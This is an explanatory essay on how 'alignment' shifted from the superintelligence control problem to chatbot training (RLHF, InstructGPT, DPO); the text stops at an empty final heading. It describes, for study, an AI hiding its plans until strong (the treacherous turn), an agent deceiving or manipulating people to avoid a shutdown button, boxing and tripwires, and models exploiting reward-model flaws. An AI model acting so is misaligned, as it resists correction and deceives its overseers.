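# How "alignment" came to mean chatbot training, and what became of "superalignment"

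## What "alignment" meant before chatbots, 2014 to 2020

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what some person or group wants, and also the research field that works on that problem. A small number of researchers who worried about machines far more capable than people began using the word around 2014. From 2021 AI developers also applied it to the training that makes chatbots helpful and inoffensive. In 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, called the problem of aligning systems much smarter than people "superalignment". The first people to use "alignment" did not all mean the same thing by it, so whether the word has lost some of its meaning depends on which early meaning is compared with later ones.

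### Superintelligence and the slightly wrong goal

Most of the early writing concerned superintelligence, an AI system much more capable than people across most intellectual tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. No such system existed, and Bostrom did not say one was close. In *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, an interview with his publisher, Oxford University Press, he described the AI of the day as mostly specialised programs that played chess or ranked search results. He also cited a survey in which the median expert gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by mid-century.

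The case for danger starts from the claim that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so a brilliant machine could in principle have no goal except making paperclips. The second claim is that almost any goal is easier to achieve if the machine has more resources, keeps running, and is protected against anyone who might change the goal. Bostrom said in the interview that a superintelligent paperclip maker would have reason to get rid of people, because they might switch it off and because their atoms could be used to make more paperclips.

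The paperclip example is exaggerated, but a goal much closer to what people want could fail too. The book excerpt *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* describes an AI whose final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only in roughly the intended way, by answering questions helpfully, having a pleasant personality and earning money. It gets better at all of this as it becomes more capable. Once it is clever enough, it works out that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve its goal more reliably. If it is still too weak to get away with that, it has reason to hide the idea until it is stronger. Bostrom called the moment when it stops hiding a "treacherous turn". The AI's early behaviour could be that of a very good chatbot, which is why people who accepted the argument put little weight on good behaviour in tests.

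Not everyone accepted it. *Superintelligence 13*, a summary for an online reading group on the book, includes the views of two sceptics. The reviewer Brian Clegg thought that people could always pull the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station. Kevin Kelly expected engineers simply to reprogram any AI whose decisions they disliked. Bostrom answered that a system able to plan would foresee such an attempt and take precautions. The article *Don’t worry about superintelligence* objects instead that people can rationally assume they will solve the problem, and that fear of a very improbable disaster should not delay the benefits of AI.

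### From "control" to "aligned"

Bostrom called the task "the control problem" rather than alignment. He treated controlling what a superintelligence would do as a new form of an old difficulty, because a developer wants an AI to carry out the developer's wishes just as an employer wants an employee to carry out the employer's. He sorted the possible solutions into capability control, which limits what the system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals. Capability control includes sealing the system off from the outside world ("boxing"), restricting its access to information, and setting tripwires that shut it down when it crosses some boundary. The control problem could therefore be solved without alignment, since a hostile superintelligence in a perfect box would count as controlled.

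Even accounts of this one chapter differ on what the AI should do. In the reading-group summary, the aim is for the AI to fulfil its developer's wishes, whereas in Danaher's *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014), the developers want it to behave in ways consistent with human flourishing. These aims are the same only if the developer's wishes are good.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of a widely used AI textbook, used wording closer to today's. In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) warned that a machine's utility function, the formula it uses to score outcomes, might not match the values of the human race. He explained that even small omissions from the objective matter. If a system optimises over *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*, it will often push the others to extreme values because nothing in the objective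 limits them. For example, a delivery robot scored only on speed could endanger people on the pavement because their safety doesn't affect its score.

Russell proposed changing the goal of AI research from pure intelligence to intelligence "provably aligned with human values". Unlike Bostrom's control problem, this covered ordinary machines. Russell thought that household robots and self-driving cars would need to learn much of the human value system, and suggested that they do so by watching people. For example, a robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning learns something about how much people value coffee, without wanting any itself. On the question of which humans' values to use, Russell said in Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* that nobody he knew in the field believed there was one universal set of values to put into the machine. He pointed to his 2019 book, where he calls that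 reading the most common misunderstanding of his proposal.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, did most to establish the word "alignment" on its own. Its best-known researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had long written of "Friendly AI", and MIRI's *New paper* (2014), an October announcement of a paper on shutting down AI systems, still used that name for the field. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares have since credited the announced paper with introducing the term "AI alignment problem". The version in the proceedings of a January 2015 workshop does not contain that phrase, though it uses "aligned" in passing.

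*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls a system corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it or turn it off. To see why this is hard to achieve, the researchers built a toy model in which an agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. Until they press the button, the agent maximises a function U_N, the programmers' flawed first attempt at stating their goals. Once they press it, the agent maximises U_S, which rewards shutting down.

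Everything turns on the size of that reward. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 to the agent. If shutting down pays 4, the agent gains by keeping people away from the button, through force or deceit. If shutting down pays 15, the agent gains by getting them to press it, perhaps by behaving alarmingly. So Soares and colleagues tried to make the agent indifferent, by adding to the shutdown reward a correction that depends on the agent's first action *a*:

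f(a) = E[U_N | button not pressed; a] − E[U_S | button pressed; a]

Here E stands for expected value. The agent now expects the same utility whether or not the button is pressed, so it shuts down on command and has no reason to use resources on the simple manipulations above. But it also has no reason to use even a tiny amount of resources to make sure that the machinery it builds will obey the button. The correction can also fail in a stranger way. Suppose U_N scores a coin toss at 10 for heads and 0 for tails. Watching the toss has an expected value of 5. But if the agent first builds an arm that presses the button whenever tails comes up, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The correction then credits the agent as though heads were certain, and the expected value rises to 10.

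The researchers found no utility function that met all their requirements. Their theorems are about idealised agents that maximise expected utility, and the researchers acknowledged that a solution might require abandoning that framework, so the results do not show that every capable AI would resist being switched off. The results do partly answer Clegg and Kelly by showing that such an agent is not automatically willing to be corrected, and that this willingness is surprisingly hard to add.

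The researchers use "aligned" when rejecting an easier fix, penalising the agent for deceiving people. An agent with the wrong goal would then search for ways to mislead its programmers that the penalty did not cover. They wrote that this search, even if it never succeeds, already implies that the agent's interests "aren't aligned with the programmers'". In this usage, a system that behaves perfectly because every bad option is blocked is still misaligned.

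On 23 December 2014, two months after announcing the shutdown paper, MIRI released its research programme in *Our new technical research agenda overview*. The programme, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), defines a smarter-than-human system as "aligned with human interests", or simply "aligned", if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". It also raises the problem of getting a system to cooperate while its programmers fix their inevitable mistakes.

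Soares and Fallenstein also wanted to know *why* a system could be trusted, since passing tests would not be enough. They cited a 2002 case in which two researchers, Bird and Layzell, used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One solution used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant would never have produced that solution. The case is good evidence that search finds loopholes, but it has no bearing on whether a machine would deceive anyone. Soares and Fallenstein also raised the possibility of having early smarter-than-human systems do some of the work of designing safer systems, provided that people could trust their research. OpenAI's 2023 plans relied heavily on a version of that idea.

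### A very broad definition and a narrow one

Yudkowsky (2015) gave the widest definition in *AI alignment*, an article for the explanatory website Arbital that he revised until January 2017. He used "alignment" to name the whole question of how to build advanced AI systems so that using them "produces good outcomes in the real world". He meant "advanced" and "good" as placeholders for ideas that people were still debating. This definition even covered the question of how fast an AI might gain capability, which is a forecast and doesn't directly concern anyone's goals.

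Yudkowsky explained the word "alignment" by comparing AI to a rocket, which has to be pointed in a particular direction once it is built. He thought "control problem" suggested that the rocket was already pointing the wrong way and people had to wrestle with it. He thought "AI safety" sounded like an optional extra, whereas engineers treat keeping a bridge up as part of building it and have no separate theory of bridge safety. He credited Russell with the term "value alignment problem" and used it for the primary subproblem, matching an AI's preferences to human ones.

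By contrast, Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, defined alignment by an AI's motive alone. He had been using Bostrom's word "control" but switched to "alignment" in 2017 at the suggestion of someone at MIRI. In April 2018 he published a definition of what is called intent alignment, in which an AI, A, is aligned with its operator, H, when A "is trying to do what H wants it to do". If A buys apples for H because it believes H likes them, A is aligned even if H prefers oranges. Teaching A about H's taste in fruit makes it a better assistant but not more aligned. An aligned AI can also misread an instruction, miss a side effect, or even build an unaligned AI by mistake.

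Christiano called the definition extremely imprecise, chiefly because nobody knew how to apply "trying" or "what H wants" to a machine. A system isn't necessarily trying to do what its training rewarded. Evolution, for example, selected humans for reproductive success, but few people spend their lives trying to maximise it.

### A foolish plan, faithfully carried out

Suppose a woman asks a present-day AI assistant to move all her savings into her brother's failing restaurant. The assistant checks that it has understood her and mentions the risk. She insists, so it makes the transfers without error, and within a year she has lost the money.

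By Christiano's definition, the assistant was aligned with her because it tried to do what she wanted and made a reasonable effort to find out what that was. This would be less clear if it had noticed that she had misread the accounts but hadn't told her, because an aligned system also tries to clarify its operator's wishes in the way she wants. Russell's version depends on what she values, which her instruction may not reveal. The assistant served her values if she cared more about her brother than about her old age, but not if she wanted a secure retirement and misjudged the restaurant.

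The other texts address more advanced systems than this assistant. Bostrom's problem concerns superintelligence, Soares and Fallenstein define "aligned" only for smarter-than-human systems, and Yudkowsky writes about advanced agents. If we ignore that difference, the assistant does badly by Soares and Fallenstein's standard, because losing one's savings is not an obviously beneficial goal, and by Yudkowsky's, because it is not a good outcome. *Corrigibility* assesses a system by its behavior toward its programmers, and the woman is not one of them.

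| Text | What should match what | Only for smarter-than-human systems? | The system's aims, or the outcome? | Is the assistant aligned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, control problem (2014) | The AI's conduct with its developer's wishes | Yes | Conduct, whether through motives or restraints | Outside its scope |
| Russell, value alignment (2014) | The machine's utility function with human values | No | Aims | Depends on what she values |
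| Soares and colleagues, *Corrigibility* (2015) | The system's motivations with its programmers' | Mainly; the problem arises once a system can plan around correction | Aims | Outside its scope |
| Soares and Fallenstein (2014) | The system's goals with human interests | Yes | Aims, reliably pursued | Outside its scope; doubtful if extended |
| Yudkowsky, Arbital (2015–17) | Advanced AI with good outcomes | In effect; "advanced" is left open | Outcome | Outside its scope; no if extended |
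| Christiano (2018) | What the AI is trying to do with what its operator wants | No, though it means little for very weak systems | Aims | Yes |

All six grew out of the fear that a system good at achieving goals would have the wrong one, and all were meant to be useful for very powerful machines. Except for Bostrom's boxes and tripwires, they also relied on how people design the system and what it aims at, rather than on guarding it afterwards.

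They differ over whose wants count, and MIRI's own documents were inconsistent on this. In 2014, some gave the target as human interests and others as the programmers' motivations. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) referred to "the interests of the operators", and *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) to operators' goals. A system that faithfully served an operator's bad goals would be aligned in this later sense, but might be disastrous for human interests.

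The sharpest early disagreement was over what the narrow definition leaves out. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, liked the definition because it isolates the urgent part of the problem. He argued that an AI that is trying to help will make mistakes but is much less likely to cause human extinction. Wei Dai, a long-standing participant in these debates, replied that some of the problems the definition leaves out are also urgent. An AI that is trying to help its users might give them power faster than their morals can adapt, invent pleasures they cannot resist, or produce wrong moral arguments that they find overwhelmingly persuasive.

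Christiano agreed that the danger was real and thought it deserved its own name. He also conceded that a definition was a bad place for a judgement about which research matters most. He based his case for putting intent alignment first on numerical estimates. He saw more than a one-in-three chance of solidly superhuman AI within about twenty years, and guessed that in those cases alignment failures would destroy perhaps 20% of the value of the future, or roughly 0.3% for each year of waiting. He thought work on how society's values change was maybe ten times less cost-effective. Dai was not persuaded, and the argument over which of the two meanings had the prior claim to the word went on for years.

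## How "aligned" came to describe language models trained on human feedback, 2021 to 2022

Christiano and Dai were arguing about machines that did not exist. In 2021 and 2022, researchers at OpenAI and at Anthropic, a rival company founded by former OpenAI staff, began to use the word "alignment" for existing language models. These are neural networks that learn to predict text, and today's chatbots run on them. Several of the people behind the new usage, including Christiano, had worked on alignment in the older sense, and they thought of language models as a place to start on the old problem.

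### Why GPT-3 did not follow instructions

OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion parameters, the numbers a network adjusts during training. It was trained to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in text from the internet. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) explained that this is a different task from safely doing what a user wants. In its example, someone asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, and GPT-3 replied with more requests of the same kind, for explanations of gravity, relativity and the big bang. Web pages often list such exercises one after another, so the reply was a plausible prediction even though it was useless as an answer.

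In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind that announcement, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues called the prediction task itself "misaligned". They did not expect a bigger network to solve the problem, because it would only be better at prediction.

Users could get better results from GPT-3 by writing their request as text that a good answer would naturally continue, for instance by putting a few questions with good answers before it. Two of the researchers held a contest to find the best opening text, spending an hour each, and the winning text was used in their experiments. GPT-3 could therefore do more than it did by default, and the first attempts to call a language model misaligned relied on this gap.

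### Reinforcement learning from human feedback, step by step

OpenAI's remedy was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that a learned predictor of human preferences scores highly. Christiano, Jan Leike and four other researchers had published an early version in 2017, for simulated robots and Atari games. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano recalled planning to have a language-model version in the first half of 2018 and a prototype of "amplification", a proposal for supervising AI on work too hard for one person to judge, by the end of that year. Both dates were far too optimistic. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in mid-2017, wanted to start with RLHF and then go beyond it by having AI systems debate each other.

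Ouyang and colleagues first had contractors write demonstrations, which were the answers they would want to see. The researchers then trained GPT-3 further on these answers, still using next-token prediction but on much better text. The training set for this step had about 13,000 prompts.

The second step was to collect comparisons. The contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. The researchers used the pairs to train a reward model, a second network that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, *r*. For each pair, training tries to reduce this loss:

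loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives the preferred answer 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the reward model in effect assigned a probability of about 82% to the contractor's choice. The loss is −log 0.82, or about 0.20. If the contractor had chosen the other answer, the loss would have been −log 0.18, or about 1.70, and training would have changed the two scores much more, in the opposite direction.

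The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 give the same loss as 2.0 and 0.5. A high score therefore means that people would probably prefer this answer to a lower-scoring one, though both may be bad. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, which also limits how well any reward model can predict their preferences.

The third step is the reinforcement learning. The model answers a prompt from a customer, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No person needs to read these answers. This makes the method cheap, but it also means that the model may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. So the researchers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model that came out of the first step:

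reward used in training = r(x, y) − β log [π_new(y | x) / π_start(y | x)]

Here π_new(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, π_start(y | x) is the same probability for the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In an invented example where β is 0.1, an answer that scores 2.0 and has become 20 times as likely as it was at the start is penalized by 0.3, which leaves 1.7. A bizarre answer that exploits a flaw in the reward model might score 2.5, but if the starting model would hardly ever have written it and it is now a million times as likely, the penalty is about 1.4, which leaves only 1.1.

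The penalty reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this at Anthropic by splitting their comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They trained a language model against the first reward model and scored its answers with the second as a check. The two scores rose together for about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first reward model gave higher scores than the second, which suggests that the language model was learning the first one's quirks. Larger reward models were less vulnerable to this.

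RLHF also made GPT-3 worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax" and worried that developers would prefer unaligned models if the tax was high. They recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the third step.

### Who first called a model "aligned"?

Even people who had followed the field closely were unsure who began describing models as more or less "aligned". In *Defining alignment research*, Richard Ngo (2024) originally blamed the alignment community for the confusion this caused. A commenter objected that the trend had started with OpenAI and ChatGPT, released in November 2022, and that most senior alignment researchers had been reluctant to talk that way. Ngo removed the passage. Others then pointed out that Bai and colleagues had used the word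 seven months before ChatGPT, and that OpenAI had used it in its January 2022 release and in a 2021 paper on code.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, July 2021) calls an existing model *misaligned*. The paper introduced Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI had trained further on public code and whose descendants powered the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. It treats misalignment as one of several hazards, alongside bias and insecure code. This was not the first time someone had connected the word with language models. Ouyang and colleagues credit Kenton and colleagues, also in 2021, with cataloguing ways language models misbehave because of misalignment.

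Chen and colleagues started from Christiano's intent alignment, but as he had pointed out, nobody knew how to apply "trying" to a machine. They settled for an informal test, under which a system is misaligned if it is "capable" of doing what people want but "chooses" not to, and merely incompetent if it lacks the ability. An appendix made this more precise. A model that outputs B when the user would prefer A is misaligned if it could have output A and could also tell situations in which the user wants A from those in which the user wants B. One way to show that a model has a capability is to elicit it with a better prompt or a little extra training.

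The experiment gave Codex three solved programming problems followed by a new one to solve. In some prompts the three solutions were correct, and in others each had a subtle bug, such as a count that was off by one. Some prompts also told the model to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs. Across 158 problems, Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones. The instruction helped only a little, and the gap was wider for larger models.

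I would expect this of a good predictor, since a file that starts with bugs will probably go on to have more of them.

 

The evidence that Codex met the definition of misalignment is stronger for its ability to write better code than for its ability to tell when the user wanted it. Codex could write better code, because it did so after correct examples. But Chen and colleagues only assumed that it could tell when the user wanted correct code, reasoning that a little training would surely teach it to recognise the instruction. They also considered whether the bugs had confused the model, but thought this unlikely because GitHub contains plenty of poor code.

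The Codex paper does not treat Codex as very harmful. It examines misalignment because the problem seemed likely to get worse as models improved. Its appendix on alignment warns that a highly capable model trained on users' approval might write code that looks good even on careful inspection but does something harmful. The same appendix suggests using RLHF, which is a kind of training on approval, to make code models more aligned.

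### Helpful, honest and harmless

In December 2021, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, by Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, defined an AI as "aligned" if it is helpful, honest and harmless. The researchers chose these words partly because they are simple and memorable, and said that whoever deploys an AI must take responsibility for how they define alignment.

The appendix defines alignment more abstractly, as the degree of overlap between the ways two agents rank outcomes. An agent whose only desire is to see another's desires satisfied is maximally aligned with it, even if it fails because of a mistaken belief, much as Christiano's assistant does when it buys the wrong fruit. Askell and colleagues argued that an assistant that was *always* helpful, honest and harmless towards a group would probably also be highly aligned with that group in this sense. The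 argument depends on the word "always", because Bostrom's AI that hides its plans until it is strong would also be helpful and harmless for a while, and no finite set of conversations could rule out such an AI.

They left open whether the ranking should be based on people's preferences, their idealised preferences or their wellbeing, and whether the AI should be aligned to its users, its developers or humanity. They also considered a fourth criterion, "handleable", meaning that an assistant responds to feedback and carries out instructions as people intend. They noted that this resembles corrigibility, which Soares and colleagues had found hard to build into an agent. They left "handleable" off the final list, although they thought an assistant without it would be less helpful and more harmful.

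For the paper, two of the researchers wrote 14 fictional conversations with a well-behaved assistant, about 4,600 words in all, and placed them before the user's message. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet the models often avoided harmful behaviour. The prompt also helped models pick the better of two answers in a set of test conversations, and it helped larger models more. Askell and colleagues doubted that prompts would be enough, since a model might only imitate an honest assistant, for example by implying that it could book a flight when it couldn't.

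They did not claim to have built an aligned system. They shared the worry that aligning extremely capable AI would be a different kind of problem, but thought the best preparation was to align current models first and then study what changed as models grew.

### InstructGPT

On 27 January 2022, OpenAI announced that InstructGPT, a family of GPT-3 models trained with RLHF, would be the default for customers using its models through its programming interface. It said that RLHF had made its models "safer, more helpful, and more aligned", and that this was the first time it had applied its alignment research to a product. Christiano and Leike both co-wrote the accompanying paper, so this was not a case of marketers taking the word from the people who had coined it.

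Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, after testing how well they could spot and respond to sensitive prompts. Most of the prompts in the data came from customers trying out an earlier version of the model on OpenAI's website. More than 96% of the data was in English, and nearly half of the requests in the comparison data were for the model to generate text, such as a story. The contractors saw only the prompt, so they had to guess what each customer had wanted.

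The result that attracted the most attention was that the contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. This fell to 71% when GPT-3 was given the winning prompt from the researchers' contest, so a good prompt could close some of the gap but far from all of it. A second group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

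Results on other measures were more mixed. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summarising, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that test whether models repeat popular falsehoods, the RLHF models generally did better than GPT-3. But the 1.3-billion-parameter model, which people preferred to the much larger GPT-3, was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 of its own size.

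InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. InstructGPT did not improve significantly on two tests of social bias. These results make sense if RLHF had mostly taught the model to do what it was told. On the day of the release, Leike told Fortune (2022) that InstructGPT was so good at following instructions that someone could easily use it to produce more racist or sexist text.

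When the researchers asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed several factors. They suspected it had learned to hedge from the contractors who graded its answers, whom they had told to reward humility about what one knows. The model also accepted a false premise, offering several theories when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating.

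Ouyang and colleagues were careful to say that they had aligned the model to the preferences of their contractors, who were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and of the researchers who wrote the contractors' instructions. Customers also had an influence because they supplied the prompts. For most of the project, OpenAI chose these customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees, which biased the group towards the company's networks. The paper disclaims any broader alignment with "human values" and says that no system can be aligned to everyone's preferences at once. It also concedes that work on current models does not directly face the problems that arise only with superhuman systems. Most earlier definitions of alignment were written with those problems in mind.

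### Anthropic's "alignment training"

By April 2022 the word needed even less explanation. Bai and colleagues called RLHF "alignment training" in the second sentence of their abstract, contrasted "aligned models" with "raw" ones, and said there was little reason to deploy a model without this training.

Unlike OpenAI, Bai and colleagues trained for harmlessness separately. Crowdworkers talked to the models and chose between two replies at each turn. In half of the project, the crowdworkers asked for help with ordinary tasks and chose the better reply. In the other half, they tried to provoke the model, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and chose the *worse* reply so that the researchers could learn what to avoid. The researchers mostly let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

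The two aims conflicted. A reward model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. Training on both kinds of data produced models that were helpful in most conversations and politely refused harmful requests. Bai and colleagues also found that the alignment tax depended on model size. Small models did worse on standard tests after RLHF, while models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did as well or better, which they called an "alignment bonus". This result favored the method, but it also made "alignment" look like something any sensible company would do to improve its product.

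### What the different measures can show

These uses conflict when a user asks for help with a bank robbery. Under the Codex paper's definition, a model that could help and knew that the user wanted help would be misaligned with that user if it refused, while under Anthropic's definition it ought to refuse. OpenAI's position was in between. Its contractors prioritized helpfulness to the user when producing the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, and the finished model usually did what it was told.

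| Text | How it describes an existing model | Whose wishes count | Main evidence | Should the model help with the robbery? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, July 2021 | Misaligned | The user's | Worse code after buggy examples | Yes, if it can |
| Askell and colleagues, December 2021 | Not yet aligned | Left open | Picking the better of two answers | No |
| OpenAI and Ouyang and colleagues, early 2022 | "More aligned", but not fully | Contractors', researchers' and customers' | How often contractors prefer its answers | Yes in training, no in the final evaluation |
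| Bai and colleagues, April 2022 | Aligned, as opposed to "raw" | Crowdworkers' | Crowdworkers' preferences and standard tests | No |

The measures also differ. Chen and colleagues tried to separate what a model cannot do from what it can do but does not, while a preference win rate combines the two. An answer about chemistry may lose because the model could not produce a better one, or because it could but did not, and the contractor's choice is the same either way. A model that got better at chemistry would win more often even if its objective had not changed.

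The InstructGPT results partly separate alignment from ability. The model with 1.3 billion parameters probably didn't know more than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, so greater knowledge is unlikely to explain why people preferred its answers. OpenAI suggested that RLHF "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, since the process used less than 2% of the computation and data of the original training. By the Codex standard, this is good evidence that GPT-3 had been misaligned with its users and that RLHF made it less so. The remaining mistakes are harder to classify. InstructGPT did worse when a request contained several constraints, such as listing ten films made in the 1930s and set in France, and a win rate doesn't show whether it was unable to satisfy them all.

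Both measures rely on what a model outputs in response to prompts that researchers chose, so neither shows why a system could be trusted, which is what Soares and Fallenstein had asked in 2014. Chen and colleagues recognised this limitation and wrote that people would need tools for understanding a model from the inside to determine whether it was aligned.

### Alignment as a stage of training

Once "alignment training" named a procedure, people could use the word "alignment" without any theory of what the model was trying to do. In autumn 2022 a Princeton University course taught "helpful, honest, harmless" as a way to understand alignment for language models. In its slides, the course still described alignment as mostly not about failures of capability, a distinction the Codex paper had also made.

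In 2023, Zhou and colleagues used a simpler procedure in *LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment*. They fine-tuned a language model on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, without reinforcement learning. They proposed that a model learns almost everything it knows in its original training, and that alignment mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. In this sense, a developer could align a model without changing its goals, or even if it had none.

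Direct preference optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues published the same year, kept the comparisons but did away with the separate reward model. It relies on a fact about the penalised reward described above. For any reward model, the best possible language model under that penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to π_start(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β). Turned around, this means that the reward can be read off from how far the language model has moved:

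r(x, y) = β log [π_new(y | x) / π_start(y | x)] + a constant that depends only on the prompt

The constant cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's. Rafailov and colleagues could therefore put this expression into the reward-model loss and train the language model directly on the comparisons. Each training step makes the preferred answer more likely, relative to the starting model, and the rejected answer less likely. *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper on adapting models to new languages, lists this method among several new ways of fitting a model to human preferences. Another method on the list needs only a label marking whether an answer is desirable, rather than comparisons.

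These methods work on preferences about anything. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how companies develop language models, treats alignment as part of the technical pipeline, and *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025), a study of programming, contrasts "alignment methods" with pretraining. *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM* (2026) measured success by having a language model rate code from 1 to 10 on five qualities, including readability and style.

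## Safety researchers' complaints about the word, and Christiano's reply, 2022 to 2023

As AI companies began using "alignment" to mean a stage of training, several people who had used the word for the older problem grew unhappy with it. They complained mostly on LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum, websites where people worried about advanced AI discuss it. They agreed that the word was causing trouble but disagreed about what it should mean.

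### Soares and the "semantic treadmill"

On 7 October 2022, nearly two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Nate Soares of MIRI posted *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?* under the name So8res. He mainly objected to the word "safety", but he remarked in passing that "alignment", his preferred word for what he cared about, was "slowly sliding backwards on the semantic treadmill" and that he might soon need a new one. On such a treadmill, people replace a word that has picked up an unwanted meaning, and then the replacement picks it up too.

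Soares disliked "safety" because it suggested that a harmless but useless machine would count as success. He called an AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that can do any intellectual work a person can) "safe" if deploying it carried no more than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people. He reasoned that almost nobody could meet even that standard with a system powerful enough to stop others from building dangerous AI, and that anyone who did could probably cut the risk much further. But he thought the purpose of the whole project was to make the long-run future go about as well as it could, not just to ensure survival.

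He took the low bar from Yudkowsky, quoting his remark that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". Yudkowsky's earlier Arbital article had used "alignment" for the whole question of how to get good outcomes from advanced AI. In the later remark, Yudkowsky may only have been naming the hardest part of that question, but anyone who learned the word from it would think alignment was about extinction.

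The next day a commenter, ThomasW, told Soares that "alignment" was "already broken". OpenAI had described InstructGPT as alignment, and ThomasW allowed that it might be, but did not see how it reduced existential risk. ThomasW preferred "safety" because people already understand it to mean preventing accidents and can be persuaded to include very large ones. Talk of near-optimal outcomes seemed worse to ThomasW, because AI researchers would take it to mean whatever they already wanted, such as a rush to utopia or image classifiers that do not make racist mistakes.

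Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares's at MIRI, settled on "AGI existential safety" for the overall aim and kept "AI alignment" for the technical side. He conceded that the second term overlapped with Russell's "value alignment" and Christiano's "intent alignment", an overlap that was several years old and that no company had caused.

### Christiano's fear of a backlash

ChatGPT gave the complaint a much larger audience. In December 2022, Christiano wrote in *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications* that he worked on alignment mainly because of the risk of an irreversible catastrophe such as human extinction, which he put at around 10–20%. He did not object to applying alignment techniques to chatbots. ChatGPT made up facts and defended them when challenged, and he considered this misalignment because its designers did not want it.

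Christiano worried that if companies used alignment to produce "extremely conservative and inoffensive systems" and held these up as its achievements, people who found the systems annoying might turn against alignment itself. He thought that if alignment worked, one developer could use it to permit sexual content or political opinions and another could use it to forbid them. He wanted to push only for developers not to deploy systems with a significant risk of killing everyone, and he feared that a vague public confusion of alignment with "corporate policies" would undermine that effort.

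One reader doubted there would be a backlash, since customers who disliked one company's AI could buy another's. People would be stuck only if a handful of large companies built every competitive system, and then they would have good reason to fear the concentration of power. The reader thought some of this fear could reasonably extend to alignment as Christiano defined it, because a method for making AI obey its designers gives them power. Christiano replied that people get politically worked up about things that hardly affect their own lives, just as someone with unusual taste can resent ugly houses without living in one. He thought the greater danger of concentrated power came from AI replacing human labour, which would let oppressive governments manage without large numbers of willing people, regardless of how many developers there were. He argued that anyone who disliked what AI did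 for their political opponents should oppose AI development directly instead of hoping nobody could control it.

Another commenter believed the backlash had already begun. Stability AI had retrained its image generator, Stable Diffusion 2.0, on data with the sexual images filtered out. Users objected, and the commenter knew of someone who had bought an expensive machine to train an alternative. But these users were angry about a filter and about worse pictures of people, so the case shows only that customers resent restrictions. A comment further down the thread is closer to what Christiano feared. Its writer thought alignment had turned into "forcing AI to express the correct politics" and asked whether anyone still cared about existential risk. One such comment is weak evidence about the public, but it shows that even someone reading Christiano's attempt to prevent the confusion could be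 confused.

### Casper's reply

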